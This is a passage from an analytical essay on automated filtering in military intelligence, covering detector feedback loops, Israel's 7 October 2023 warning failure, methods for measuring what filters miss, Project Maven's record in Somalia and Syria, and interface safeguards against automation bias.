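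The military loop is worse in some respects. In the urn model, every find is a real crime, but a detector also produces false alarms. A farming valley whose crop sprayers trigger 40 false alarms can attract more flights than a valley with 20 launchers, unless analysts remove the false alarms before anyone counts the alerts. An enemy who understands the rule can also exploit it by parking a few cheap decoys in the north and moving launchers through the south.

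### Training on what the filter kept

Retraining a detector on its own alerts can reinforce its tendency to miss certain targets. Suppose that 100 launchers stand in the open and 100 under netting, and that the detector flags 90 of the first group and 20 of the second. If developers build the next training set from confirmed alerts, netted launchers make up 18 percent of the launcher examples (20 ÷ 110), although they are half of all launchers.

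The damage is greater if the developers also use footage without alerts as examples of empty ground. The 80 missed launchers are in that footage, so the new detector learns to treat them as background. Four of every five netted launchers in the training data have the wrong label, which pulls their scores towards 0.2, as inconsistent annotation would. The next detector would miss nearly all of them, and the training set after that would contain even fewer correctly labelled examples.

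Analysts' mistakes can enter the training data the same way. If a hurried analyst confirms a tractor as a launcher, the next detector trained on that image learns to make the same mistake with more confidence. The NGA's transfer of labelling from contractors to its own analysts could spread such errors, although the analysts know the subject better and can also label objects that the software missed.

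These figures are illustrative, and the loop is not inevitable. Developers can have people label a random sample of the footage, or they can use detections from another sensor, which would serve the same purpose as the outside reports in the policing model.

### How organisations adapt

An organisation that relies on a filter needs fewer people to search raw data, and the skill disappears as experienced analysts leave. If a third of the analysts leave each year and their replacements handle only alerts, only 30 percent of the staff will have searched unfiltered data after three years, and 9 percent after six. By then the organisation would struggle to check the filter or work without it.

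Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for military intelligence, made such a shift. One person told The Washington Post, in an investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, that 60 percent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technical roles by October 2023, twice the share of a decade earlier. Three people said the unit had cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, had written in a book that technology could replace 80 percent of foreign-language analysts within five years.

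An internal audit found that some of the unit's language software misinterpreted important Arabic slang. Hamas, the militant group that ruled Gaza, often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish the two meanings. But the unit could not have gone back to listening to everything, because it was intercepting far more conversations than its analysts could handle. Ynet reported that after the October attack, the unit sought more Arabic-speaking analysts, including some to evaluate its AI systems. These accounts describe jobs without measuring skills, so they do not establish how much ability the unit lost.

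Priorities can also shift towards whatever a system counts. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff who championed the technology, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the software produced 100 a day. In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Hanauer and Connell (2024) write that much of Israel's collection in Gaza served air strikes. This collection located bases, tunnels and rocket sites but could not reveal what Hamas's leaders intended. Analysts can therefore identify many more targets without learning more about when the enemy plans to attack.

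Reorganisation can then remove the people who might have noticed. Southern Command, the regional headquarters responsible for Gaza, had a warning department that gathered its own intelligence and looked for signs of attack. According to *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* (Ilnai, 2024), the army moved this collection to the Gaza Division, a lower headquarters on the border, in 2018 and left the department to look for anomalies in what the division collected. Some officers objected that warning needs duplication. The department had become a second filter, so it could not find anything the division had not collected.

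### The attack of 7 October 2023

Hamas fighters broke through a $1.1 billion high-tech barrier on the Gaza border that morning. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. The army and Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, later said they had relied on technology at the expense of human intelligence. That criticism covers much more than automated filtering, because the technology included walls, cameras and telephone interception.

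#### What Israel was not monitoring

For years, Unit 8200 had concentrated on senior Hamas leaders. Its deliberate policy was not to actively monitor lower-ranking commanders and fighters, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, a summary of the army's own investigation. Military intelligence had no location data for the attackers even while thousands of their phones and radios were operating inside Israel.

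Hanauer and Connell write that in 2021 intelligence officials also reduced the number of people covering Gaza and paused collection overnight and at weekends. The attack began early on a Saturday. Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies because it considered this a waste of effort, and the Israelis later found handheld radios on dead attackers.

Gaza was like the southern valley in that less listening produced fewer reports, which made it easier to believe that Hamas was quiet. But Israeli leaders cut back on listening because they considered Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank more urgent. Neither account says that software recommended the cuts.

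#### The warning model

Southern Command did use a filter of a kind on the night before the attack. Ilnai describes a warning model for raids, which was a list of unusual activities that together would suggest an attack. He does not say that it involved AI. The most important sign on the list concerned the Nukhba, Hamas's commando force. Israeli officers expected that before a raid, the Nukhba would enter tunnels near the border and their phones would disappear from the network.

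On the evening of 6 October, Shin Bet noticed that dozens of Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza. The command's intelligence officer consulted the model and asked about the phones. Unit 8200 and Shin Bet told him that the phones were still within range, so the model did not indicate a raid. Most of the fighters did not yet know about the attack. They got their orders at about 4 a.m. and crossed the border above ground.

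How reassuring the phones should have been depends on how a raid would begin, and the model's answer relied on an assumption about Hamas's methods. Suppose an officer put the chance of a raid at 10 percent before consulting the model, and that the phones always stay in range when there is no raid. If 95 percent of raids start in tunnels, finding the phones in range lowers the chance to 0.6 percent. If only half do, the chance falls only to 5.3 percent.

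Ilnai's account is hard to reconcile with the army's finding that nobody actively monitored the lower ranks. The agencies may have checked only whether certain phones were connected, without following their owners' movements or calls, but that is a guess. Ynetnews reported that a later review of the army's investigations gave the one into the night before the attack a red rating, the worst of three colours, so that investigation's findings need some caution.

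#### Five signs, five explanations

Ynetnews reports that at least five warning signs arrived that evening and night, including the SIM cards and suspicious rocket movements. Intelligence officers explained each one, mainly by noting that something similar had happened before without an attack. The border was also unusually calm, and one duty officer told investigators he had "nothing to write" in his daily report.

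Weak signs can matter when combined. If each of five independent signs is twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night, they multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32. A chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 3 percent, which would be enough to justify waking the soldiers on the border. The actual signs were probably not independent, because a single Hamas exercise could have caused several of them. The real figure would therefore have been lower.

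The investigators thought an alert would have been likely if a single authority had had all the information. That supports combining data, and software might have helped. But the army also withheld information from its own troops to protect its sources, and better data fusion would not have changed that decision.

#### People did raise warnings

Israel had human warnings. Shin Bet learned of a Hamas invasion plan as early as 2018 but did not consider it realistic, according to Michigan Public (2025). More than a year before the attack, military intelligence had a 40-page version, code-named Jericho Wall, which Hanauer and Connell say the attackers followed almost exactly. Officers briefed the heads of military intelligence and Southern Command on it in May 2022, but senior officials believed Hamas could not carry it out.

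In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, known publicly as V., reported that Hamas was training large forces to seize Israeli villages. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer called her scenario "imaginary". *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) describes a later report in which the unit warned that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages. According to Ilnai, the report went to the Gaza Division but not to Southern Command's intelligence staff.

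Soldiers who watched the border through cameras also reported drills, drones and people studying the fence. A superior threatened one of them with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense" about an attack, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*. Other officials told Ilnai that the command took the observers' reports seriously but saw no change in Hamas's routine. But the routine had changed, as the daily convoy of trucks along the fence had grown from one to ten and then to about 30, and everyone had become used to it.

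A Shin Bet informant in Gaza also warned of an attack. His handlers' managers decided that more intelligence would follow if the plan was real, and they did not pass the report on. Waiting for confirmation is unreliable when an agency has already cut the collection that might provide it.

#### How much to blame on automated filtering

Two former senior commanders made the strongest criticism of AI, telling The Washington Post that the intense focus on it was a significant reason for the surprise. Unit 8200 had once let junior analysts take warnings straight to top commanders. The two former commanders said that the emphasis on technology had eroded this practice, and that an experienced analyst who had uncovered Hamas's plans could not get a meeting in time. Both spoke anonymously, so readers cannot tell whether they had lost influence in the reorganisation.

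The accusation that AI caused the failure also came before most of the evidence. Palazzo and Crowther (2023) made it in *Israel's overreliance on AI* three days after the attack, before Sergeant V.'s warnings were public. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, sent his staff a letter two weeks before the attack warning that the intelligence failure of 1973 could happen again.

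| What went wrong | Role of automated filtering |
|---|---|
| Israel did not monitor lower-ranking fighters | None reported; a policy decision |
| The warning model indicated no raid | A checklist that people wrote and interpreted |
| An officer dismissed Sergeant V.'s warning | None; he had read it and disagreed |
| Junior analysts could not reach top commanders | Indirect, if the critics are right about the reorganisation |
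| Some intelligence that night was not analysed in time | Unknown |

Automated filtering in the strict sense therefore explains little of what is publicly known about the 2023 failure. The turn towards AI may have made it harder for warnings to circulate inside Unit 8200, but better access to them would probably not have been enough, because senior commanders had already seen the invasion plan and rejected it. Israeli intelligence made much the same mistake in 1973, long before it had any such software. It had ample evidence that Egypt and Syria would attack, but explained it away because it believed Egypt would not fight without a stronger air force. Hanauer and Connell likewise put most of the blame for 2023 on leaders who moved resources away from Gaza and ignored their analysts.

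The last row of the table could change this assessment. A person involved in the army's investigations told Ilnai that several items collected that night might have changed the intelligence picture but "got stuck in the pipeline". Automated filtering would deserve more of the blame if software had ranked those items too low for anyone to read in time, but not if they were waiting for an officer who was home for the holiday.

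## Measuring misses and effects in the field

To find out what its filter misses, an army has to check the data it filtered out. Checking alerts is easier because they are already on the screen, but it measures only precision, the share of alerts that are correct.

In the million-tile example with the high threshold, the unit confirms 120 launchers. The unit would see the same alerts whether the filter missed 0, 80 or 1,000 other launchers, although recall would be 100, 60 or 11 percent.

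Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when only patients who test positive get a second, more reliable test, so nobody finds the patients the first test wrongly cleared. In a military unit, the bias also favours high thresholds, because they usually improve precision.

Lawyers had the same problem when they began to search documents by computer. In American lawsuits each side has to hand over the relevant documents, which may be scattered among many irrelevant ones. In 1985 the information scientists David Blair and M. E. Maron published a test of a computer search of about 40,000 documents from one lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75 percent of the relevant documents and believed they had them, but they had about 20 percent. Nearly 80 percent of the documents they retrieved were relevant, which may be why nobody suspected that so many others were missing.

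Blair and Maron found the shortfall by sampling documents that the searches had not returned. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from.

### Random samples of discarded data

Lawyers now call the share of discarded documents that are relevant the "elusion rate", and they estimate it by reading a random sample. A military unit can do the same with discarded tiles. If a share *p* of them show a launcher, the chance that a sample of *n* tiles contains none is

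(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.1 percent of the discarded tiles contained a launcher, a random sample of 3,000 would contain no launchers about 5 percent of the time. So if the unit checks 3,000 discarded tiles and finds no launcher, it can be 95 percent confident that the share is below 0.1 percent. (For a sample of *n* tiles, the limit is about 3/*n*.) With nearly a million discarded tiles, that limit still allows for about 1,000 missed launchers.

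The same result would satisfy a court. Suppose a legal search also covers a million items, of which about 5 percent are relevant.

| | Legal search | Launcher search |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant items found | 49,000 | 120 |
| Discarded items checked, none relevant | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Upper limit on misses | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Recall is at least | 98% | 11% |

Lowering the limit to 100 launchers requires about 30,000 clean tiles. At 30 seconds a tile, that is 250 hours of work, compared with 25 for the smaller sample.

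The unit would probably find at least one launcher in 30,000 tiles anyway. With the high threshold, the filter misses 80 launchers, so a sample of 3,000 tiles would contain none of them about four times in five, and a sample of 30,000 only about one time in eleven. The larger sample would most likely contain two or three. If it contained two, 250 hours of work would only narrow the number of missed launchers to between 12 and 210, which puts recall between 36 and 91 percent.

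These figures assume that the people checking the sample recognise every launcher. If they overlook 30 percent, as people in the visual-search experiments did when targets were rare, the limit after 3,000 clean tiles rises from about 1,000 to about 1,400.

Random sampling can expose a filter that overlooks something common, such as lorries on a supply road. But when targets are rare, finding none in a sample of any practical size is almost no evidence that the filter works. A commander should not be reassured to hear that "we checked 3,000 discarded images and found nothing".

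A unit can find more misses in the same time by sampling where they are likely. The 8,558 tiles between the low and high thresholds contain 60 of the 80 missed launchers. Checking 1,500 of these tiles at random takes 12.5 hours and should find about ten launchers. From that, the unit could infer that this band alone contains roughly 30 to 100 launchers, so recall is at most about 80 percent. Blair and Maron did something similar when they sampled mainly from groups of documents that seemed likely to contain relevant ones. But the method gives no useful information about the 20 launchers with the lowest scores, which may be the best hidden.

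These measurements require that the data still exist. A drone that sends only its detections would also have to send some randomly chosen pictures. A hundred pictures of 20 kilobytes each would take under three minutes on the slow link described earlier, which seems a small burden on most flights.

### Planted targets

A unit can also measure recall with targets whose position it already knows. It might park its own launchers under netting along a drone's route, or insert old pictures of launchers into the incoming stream. Airports use the second method to test screeners, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them.

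If 150 of 200 planted launchers raise an alert, recall is 75 percent, give or take 6 percentage points. For a rare target, a random sample would have to be impractically large to estimate recall this precisely.

A test with planted launchers gives a detection rate that is valid only for similar launchers. The detector from the retraining example flags 90 percent of launchers in the open and 20 percent of those under netting. If four-fifths of the planted launchers are in the open, it finds 76 percent of them. If the enemy hides half of its launchers under netting, the detector finds only 55 percent of the enemy's launchers. An army can copy the camouflage it has seen, but it has no examples of camouflage that has worked, because nobody has spotted it.

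Where the unit inserts the test targets determines which parts of the system are tested. A picture added just before the detector tests only the detector, and it may have faint edges that make it easier for software to find. Placing a real vehicle in a field costs far more but tests everything from the camera to the analyst, including the compression that blurs camouflage netting.

Somebody has to remove the planted launchers from the records after the test. Wrong labels easily survive in merged databases, so an unmarked test image could later appear as a real target.

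### Full review of a subset

The third method is to have people review a sample of the data in full without seeing the alerts. This is practical for video. Sixty camera views running around the clock produce 10,080 hours a week, and watching a random 1 percent of them takes about 100 hours, a week's work for two and a half analysts.

Suppose the reviewers find 15 vehicles in those hours and the filter found 12, with 10 on both lists. The filter caught 10 of the reviewers' 15, which suggests a recall of 67 percent. Dividing the filter's 12 by this recall gives an estimated total of 18 vehicles. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of the marked ones turn up in the next catch.

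The estimate of the filter's recall is too high if people and software overlook the same vehicles. If six more vehicles were hidden under netting and neither noticed them, the true total would be 24 and the filter's recall would be 50 percent. Reviewers can correct some of this error with other sources, such as intercepted radio signals or pictures taken after the vehicles moved.

Courts sometimes test people and software together. In an American price-fixing case about broiler chickens, a 2018 order required an expert to review 3,000 documents. Lawyers had marked 500 as relevant and 500 as irrelevant, and the software had discarded the other 2,000 before any lawyer read them. The expert did not know which group a document belonged to. The same design would suit a military unit, with confirmed alerts, dismissed alerts and discarded tiles as the three groups. It would also reveal launchers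 that the filter had flagged but an analyst had dismissed as lorries.

### The MASAI trial of breast screening

These methods measure what a filter misses, but not whether people do better with the filter than without it. That requires comparing the two groups. The best example is from medicine, where the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women who attended breast screening in 2021 and 2022 to have their mammograms read in one of two ways.

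In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring mammograms. It worked as a triage system, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

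The researchers then waited two years for interval cancers to appear, meaning cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Some of these grew after the screening, and others were missed. *The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
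| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (the medical term for recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44 percent less reading and found more cancers. The trial's main aim was to show that the AI group did not have many more interval cancers, and it succeeded. The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the trial did not show that AI reduces them.

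The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the next two years. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm. Even so, these results are much stronger evidence for a filter than any army has published.

A battlefield lacks most of what made the trial possible, above all the later confirmation of misses. A woman with an undetected tumour usually falls ill and sees a doctor, and Swedish registers record the diagnosis. If an undetected launcher drives away and later fires, the army may trace the launch to a place the drone had filmed, but if the launcher only changes position, the army has no evidence of the miss.

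Targets were also far more common. Nearly 8 in 1,000 women in the AI group had cancer, while only 2 in 10,000 tiles contained a launcher. Even so, only 175 interval cancers occurred among 106,000 women. Tumours also could not adapt to the software as an enemy might, and the clinics' equipment did not change as battlefield sensors can when the front line moves.

An army could still borrow the design for recorded flights. It would randomly assign half of the recordings to analysts with the filter and half to analysts without it, and give both groups the same time limit. A third team with ample time would establish what was there. To reliably tell a recall of 60 percent from one of 70 percent, the army would need about 350 vehicles in each half of the recordings. That is feasible for lorries and artillery but not for launchers that appear twice a month.

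### Military exercises and official figures

The most cited American result comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which about 20 people matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. The comparison is demanding in one respect, because the assessment CSIS quotes says the older cell was widely viewed as the most efficient in American military history.

A hundredfold reduction in staff is hard to dismiss, but the filter does not account for all of it. Computers and communications improved over the two decades between the cells, and the Maven Smart System also replaced the work of carrying data from one terminal to another, which has little to do with recognising vehicles. A headcount also does not measure how many targets the cell missed. Organisers of an exercise usually know where every vehicle is, so they were unusually well placed to calculate recall. CSIS writes that the platform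 can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but it gives no recall figure.

Wartime figures also measure output. *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn declaration that AI had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours. The school in Minab would count towards such a total like any other target.

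Official reviews contain little about accuracy. In an April 2025 report cited by CSIS, the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon's wider programme for connecting sensors and commanders had no guiding framework, no tracking of progress towards concrete goals, and limited awareness of what had been learned from earlier experiments. Outsiders have little chance of getting any measurements the Pentagon has made of Maven's recall in the field, because the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, according to Kraus.

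Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026). A manufacturer has no obvious reason to understate its own product's performance. Pilots who watch the video provide a kind of independent review because they can see when the software fails to recognise something, but they would not notice targets that both they and the software miss.

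Measuring harm to civilians requires knowing which strikes involved the software, and that can be uncertain. After American air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets. Airwars reports that the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty, and identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But Central Command said it "did not know" when asked about AI's part in the strikes, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

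### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars and The Intercept tried to work around this secrecy by comparing two periods. In November 2026 they published journalist Namir Shabibi's analysis of American strikes in Somalia, where the Maven team installed its software at Baledogle air base in December 2017. The "before" and "after" columns in this table each cover two years. The counts come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the analysis, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

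| | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He does not claim that Maven caused the rise in civilian deaths, and he names other changes that contributed. But the headline suggests that it did, so the claim is worth testing.

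The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. If the rate had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

The timing suggests that the rise in strikes was mainly due to political decisions, though Maven could have contributed, since finding more targets was one of its aims. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes.

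That was nine months before Maven arrived, and the number of strikes rose before the software could have had any effect. The War Horse, which also uses Airwars' data, counts 19 strikes in 2016. If the two counts use the same definitions, some 45 of the 64 strikes in the "before" period took place in 2017 or the last weeks of 2015. On that assumption, the rate more than doubled to about 45 strikes a year without Maven, and then rose to about 76.

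Later strike counts also fit the political explanation. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term and 51 in the four years under Biden, when Maven improved and spread through the American forces. After Trump returned to office, strikes rose again, to at least 104 in the first eleven months of 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Maven may have made each surge easier to carry out, but it evidently did not force anyone to strike more often.

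The increase in harm per strike could be due to chance. The rate rose from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about 9, to one in five of 153, or about 31. If each strike is treated as independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four. The looser rules could also explain the increase, because they allowed strikes with a greater risk to civilians.

The troops in Somalia disconnected the software at first, so part of the "after" period did not really test it either. They used it more later, but no public source gives the date. If it stayed off for six months, a quarter of the "after" period should be counted as "before".

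Changes in record-keeping may also matter. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. If Airwars then searched local reports more thoroughly than the Bureau had, it would have recorded more deaths even if the actual number had not changed, much as more drone flights over a valley produce more detections.

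The same page gives an estimate of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions over the whole campaign since 2007. Yet the minimum counts in the analysis total 104 for just four years. The analysis probably includes strikes that Airwars attributes to the United States with less confidence.

Official figures are not enough to establish how many civilians were killed. The Intercept (2020) reported that by February 2020 the US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade. Airwars put the number of deaths up to 6,800 percent higher, which would be about 138. In 2025 the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

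The Somali data therefore don't show whether Maven increased harm, reduced it or made no difference. Shabibi's own conclusion still holds, because nobody has produced evidence that Maven reduced harm. The Pentagon could test Maven's effect with far better data by comparing strikes that began with an alert to strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' version of the analysis, notes that the number of Maven-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria is still classified.

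### The van at Barisha

Shabibi also describes the American special forces raid of 26 October 2019 on the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance cameras were pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. This part of the story became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book on Maven.

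The attack killed two men in a van, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. It also blew off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat, who said they were driving him home from work at an olive press. The Pentagon maintained that they were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties in Baghdadi raid* (2023) examined the military's report on the incident, which NPR had to sue to obtain. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van turn towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead of it. They let it drive 165 metres before an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

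The military gave no evidence that the men were combatants beyond the troops' judgement at the time. A pilot thought he had seen weapons exploding in the van, but the investigators could not establish what the explosion was. They apparently never contacted Barakat. NPR (2024) reported that a second review was nearly finished, but according to Shabibi the Pentagon never released the results.

Even if the men were civilians, the detector made no error, because it found a vehicle that was there. Any measure of recall would count this as a success, and an especially impressive one because people had missed the vehicle. The mistake would be deciding that the vehicle was a threat, and the software did not decide that.

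The alert may have given the troops more time. At 15 miles an hour, the van needed about 25 seconds to cover those 165 metres, and nobody used that time to warn the driver. Without the alert, however, the troops might have noticed the van later, or it might have driven past unharmed. The parts of the military report that NPR describes credit troops with seeing the van and do not mention software, so even the order of events depends on Manson's sources.

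### The argument that filtering improves accuracy

Supporters of filtering first point to how much information nobody used. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his forces often left a lot of it "on the floor". Some of that information would have concerned civilians. Someone who has watched a house for longer is more likely to know that a family lives there.

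On Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson described US forces who were about to hit a target when a farmer walked across the field. They called off the strike in time, but people took about 40 seconds to notice him, whereas the AI spotted him very quickly. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, the AI needed less than a second when the team tested it on the same video feed. If that test came later, a person saved the farmer and the software would only have done it sooner. Comparing people and software on the same footage is a sound method, but one case is a small sample. The comparison also doesn't measure how often the same detector mistook a tree for a person, as it did in its early days.

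Maven was not used in the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed AI for drone video. The argument has some merit, because the Air Force's inspector general said that the footage showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though the child was easy to miss. A detector might have marked the child. But the military had also spent hours mistaking an aid worker for a militant, and a box labelled "person" or "car" would not have corrected that.

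Another team member, who had seen American forces attack their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that the machine "can't be worse than a human". Maven did worse than analysts in published tests, so this is wrong as a general claim, but it may often be right about tired people under fire. A Google engineer who opposed the project objected that people always say AI will save lives without specifying how, though the farmer's case is at least one specific answer.

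Much of the disagreement arises because supporters usually measure harm per strike, while critics often measure total harm. Suppose a filter reduces civilian deaths per strike by 30 percent but makes targets so much easier to find that the number of strikes doubles. Total deaths then rise by 40 percent (0.7 × 2 = 1.4), and both sides can cite correct figures. With twice as many strikes, the filter would have to halve deaths per strike to keep the total unchanged. Supporters can reply that the extra strikes may shorten a war or prevent enemy attacks. Palantir similarly told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven helps to deter wars and protects civilians when wars occur. No one has put numbers on these benefits.

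A defence official recently called the Maven Smart System a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. The claim is testable in principle, but the Pentagon has cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 employees to nine, and those who remain say they are not allowed to investigate incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab.

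## Interface changes, working rules and law

Some safeguards against a misleading filter help people judge an alert, such as having analysts record their own opinion before they see the software's score. Others change which data people see, such as setting aside time to review video that raised no alert. Talbert, who described the triage trap, warns that extra checks at the screen cannot fully prevent it unless doctrine also specifies what systems must show.

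The earlier example with 200 launchers supports his view. Better judgment of alerts could raise the number found from 96 to at most 120, because the other 80 launchers triggered no alert.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Can it recover a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgment before the score | Accepting wrong advice | Some right advice rejected | No |
| Rejection as easy as approval | Accepting wrong advice | Redesigning the software | No |
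| Separate finder and authoriser | Acting on one person's mistake | Staff and delay | No |
| Written reason | Approving without thinking | A sentence per decision | No |
| Competing explanations | Seeing only one answer | Longer checks | Only if the system kept the item |
| Age and source of each record | Acting on old or copied records | Data entry and regular reviews | Rarely |
| Keeping raw data | Losing missed items for good | Storage and transmission | Yes, if someone looks |
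| Time for unflagged data | Never looking where there is no alert | Less time for alerts | Yes |

### Helping people judge an alert

A high confidence score can sway an analyst's judgment. Talbert therefore proposes that software show its recommendation but hide the score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. Experiments outside the military support a stronger version, in which people answer before they see any advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar designs on 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

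Answering first can also make people reject good advice. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Suppose analysts confirm 10 percent of 1,500 false alarms and 80 percent of 120 correct alerts, and answering first lowers both rates by five percentage points. The target list would then lose 75 false entries and six real launchers, which most units would probably accept.

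Talbert's version may have a smaller effect because the analyst has already seen the yellow box. Hiding the box would not be enough if every image on the list came from an alert. The unit would also have to mix in images without alerts, which takes more time.

Talbert argues that approval also becomes the default if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one. At two seconds a click, rejecting 1,500 false alarms takes more than four hours with five clicks and 50 minutes with one. The evidence for making rejection as quick as approval is indirect. A 2019 analysis of 58 studies found that people choose an option considerably more often when it is preselected, but the studies covered subjects such as shopping and health, not targeting. Changing the buttons takes little effort, however, and Talbert also wants analysts to have easy access to the underlying evidence so that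 they don't simply reject alerts faster.

Where staffing allows, he would have one person find a target and another authorise the attack. American forces mostly do this already, and a small unit can use a short pause or a second check instead. As with the repeated reviews of the Minab record, the rule helps only if the second person examines the evidence rather than relying on the finder's label.

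Having two people watch the same screen may not reduce errors in using automation. In a 2000 study of simulated flying tasks by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice from the automation and to overlook events it had not reported.

Talbert's other rule is that decision-makers must state in one sentence why a target meets the criteria at that moment, and authorisation pauses if they cannot. The closest experiments concern accountability rather than written reasons. Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. An earlier study of professional pilots found no clear benefit when experimenters imposed accountability, but pilots who felt responsible of their own accord checked the automation more. An officer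 could easily paste the same sentence into 400 approvals, and Talbert likewise expects the rule to fail where it becomes a ritual.

Who has to write the explanation also matters. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a signed explanation for every rejected request under new counter-drone rules, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo covers approvals for counter-drone systems, not the choice of targets, but it requires a reason for refusal, while Talbert wants a reason for approval.

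### Changing what people see

Talbert wants doctrine to define when a system must show rival explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. For the tractor, an analyst would see both scores, 0.68 for a launcher and 0.65 for a farm vehicle. The high threshold in the million-tile example produces about 1,620 alerts. Spending ten extra seconds on each would take 4.5 hours, but the two analysts have only 2.5 hours left in their shifts. The unit would have to limit the extra information to alerts with close scores.

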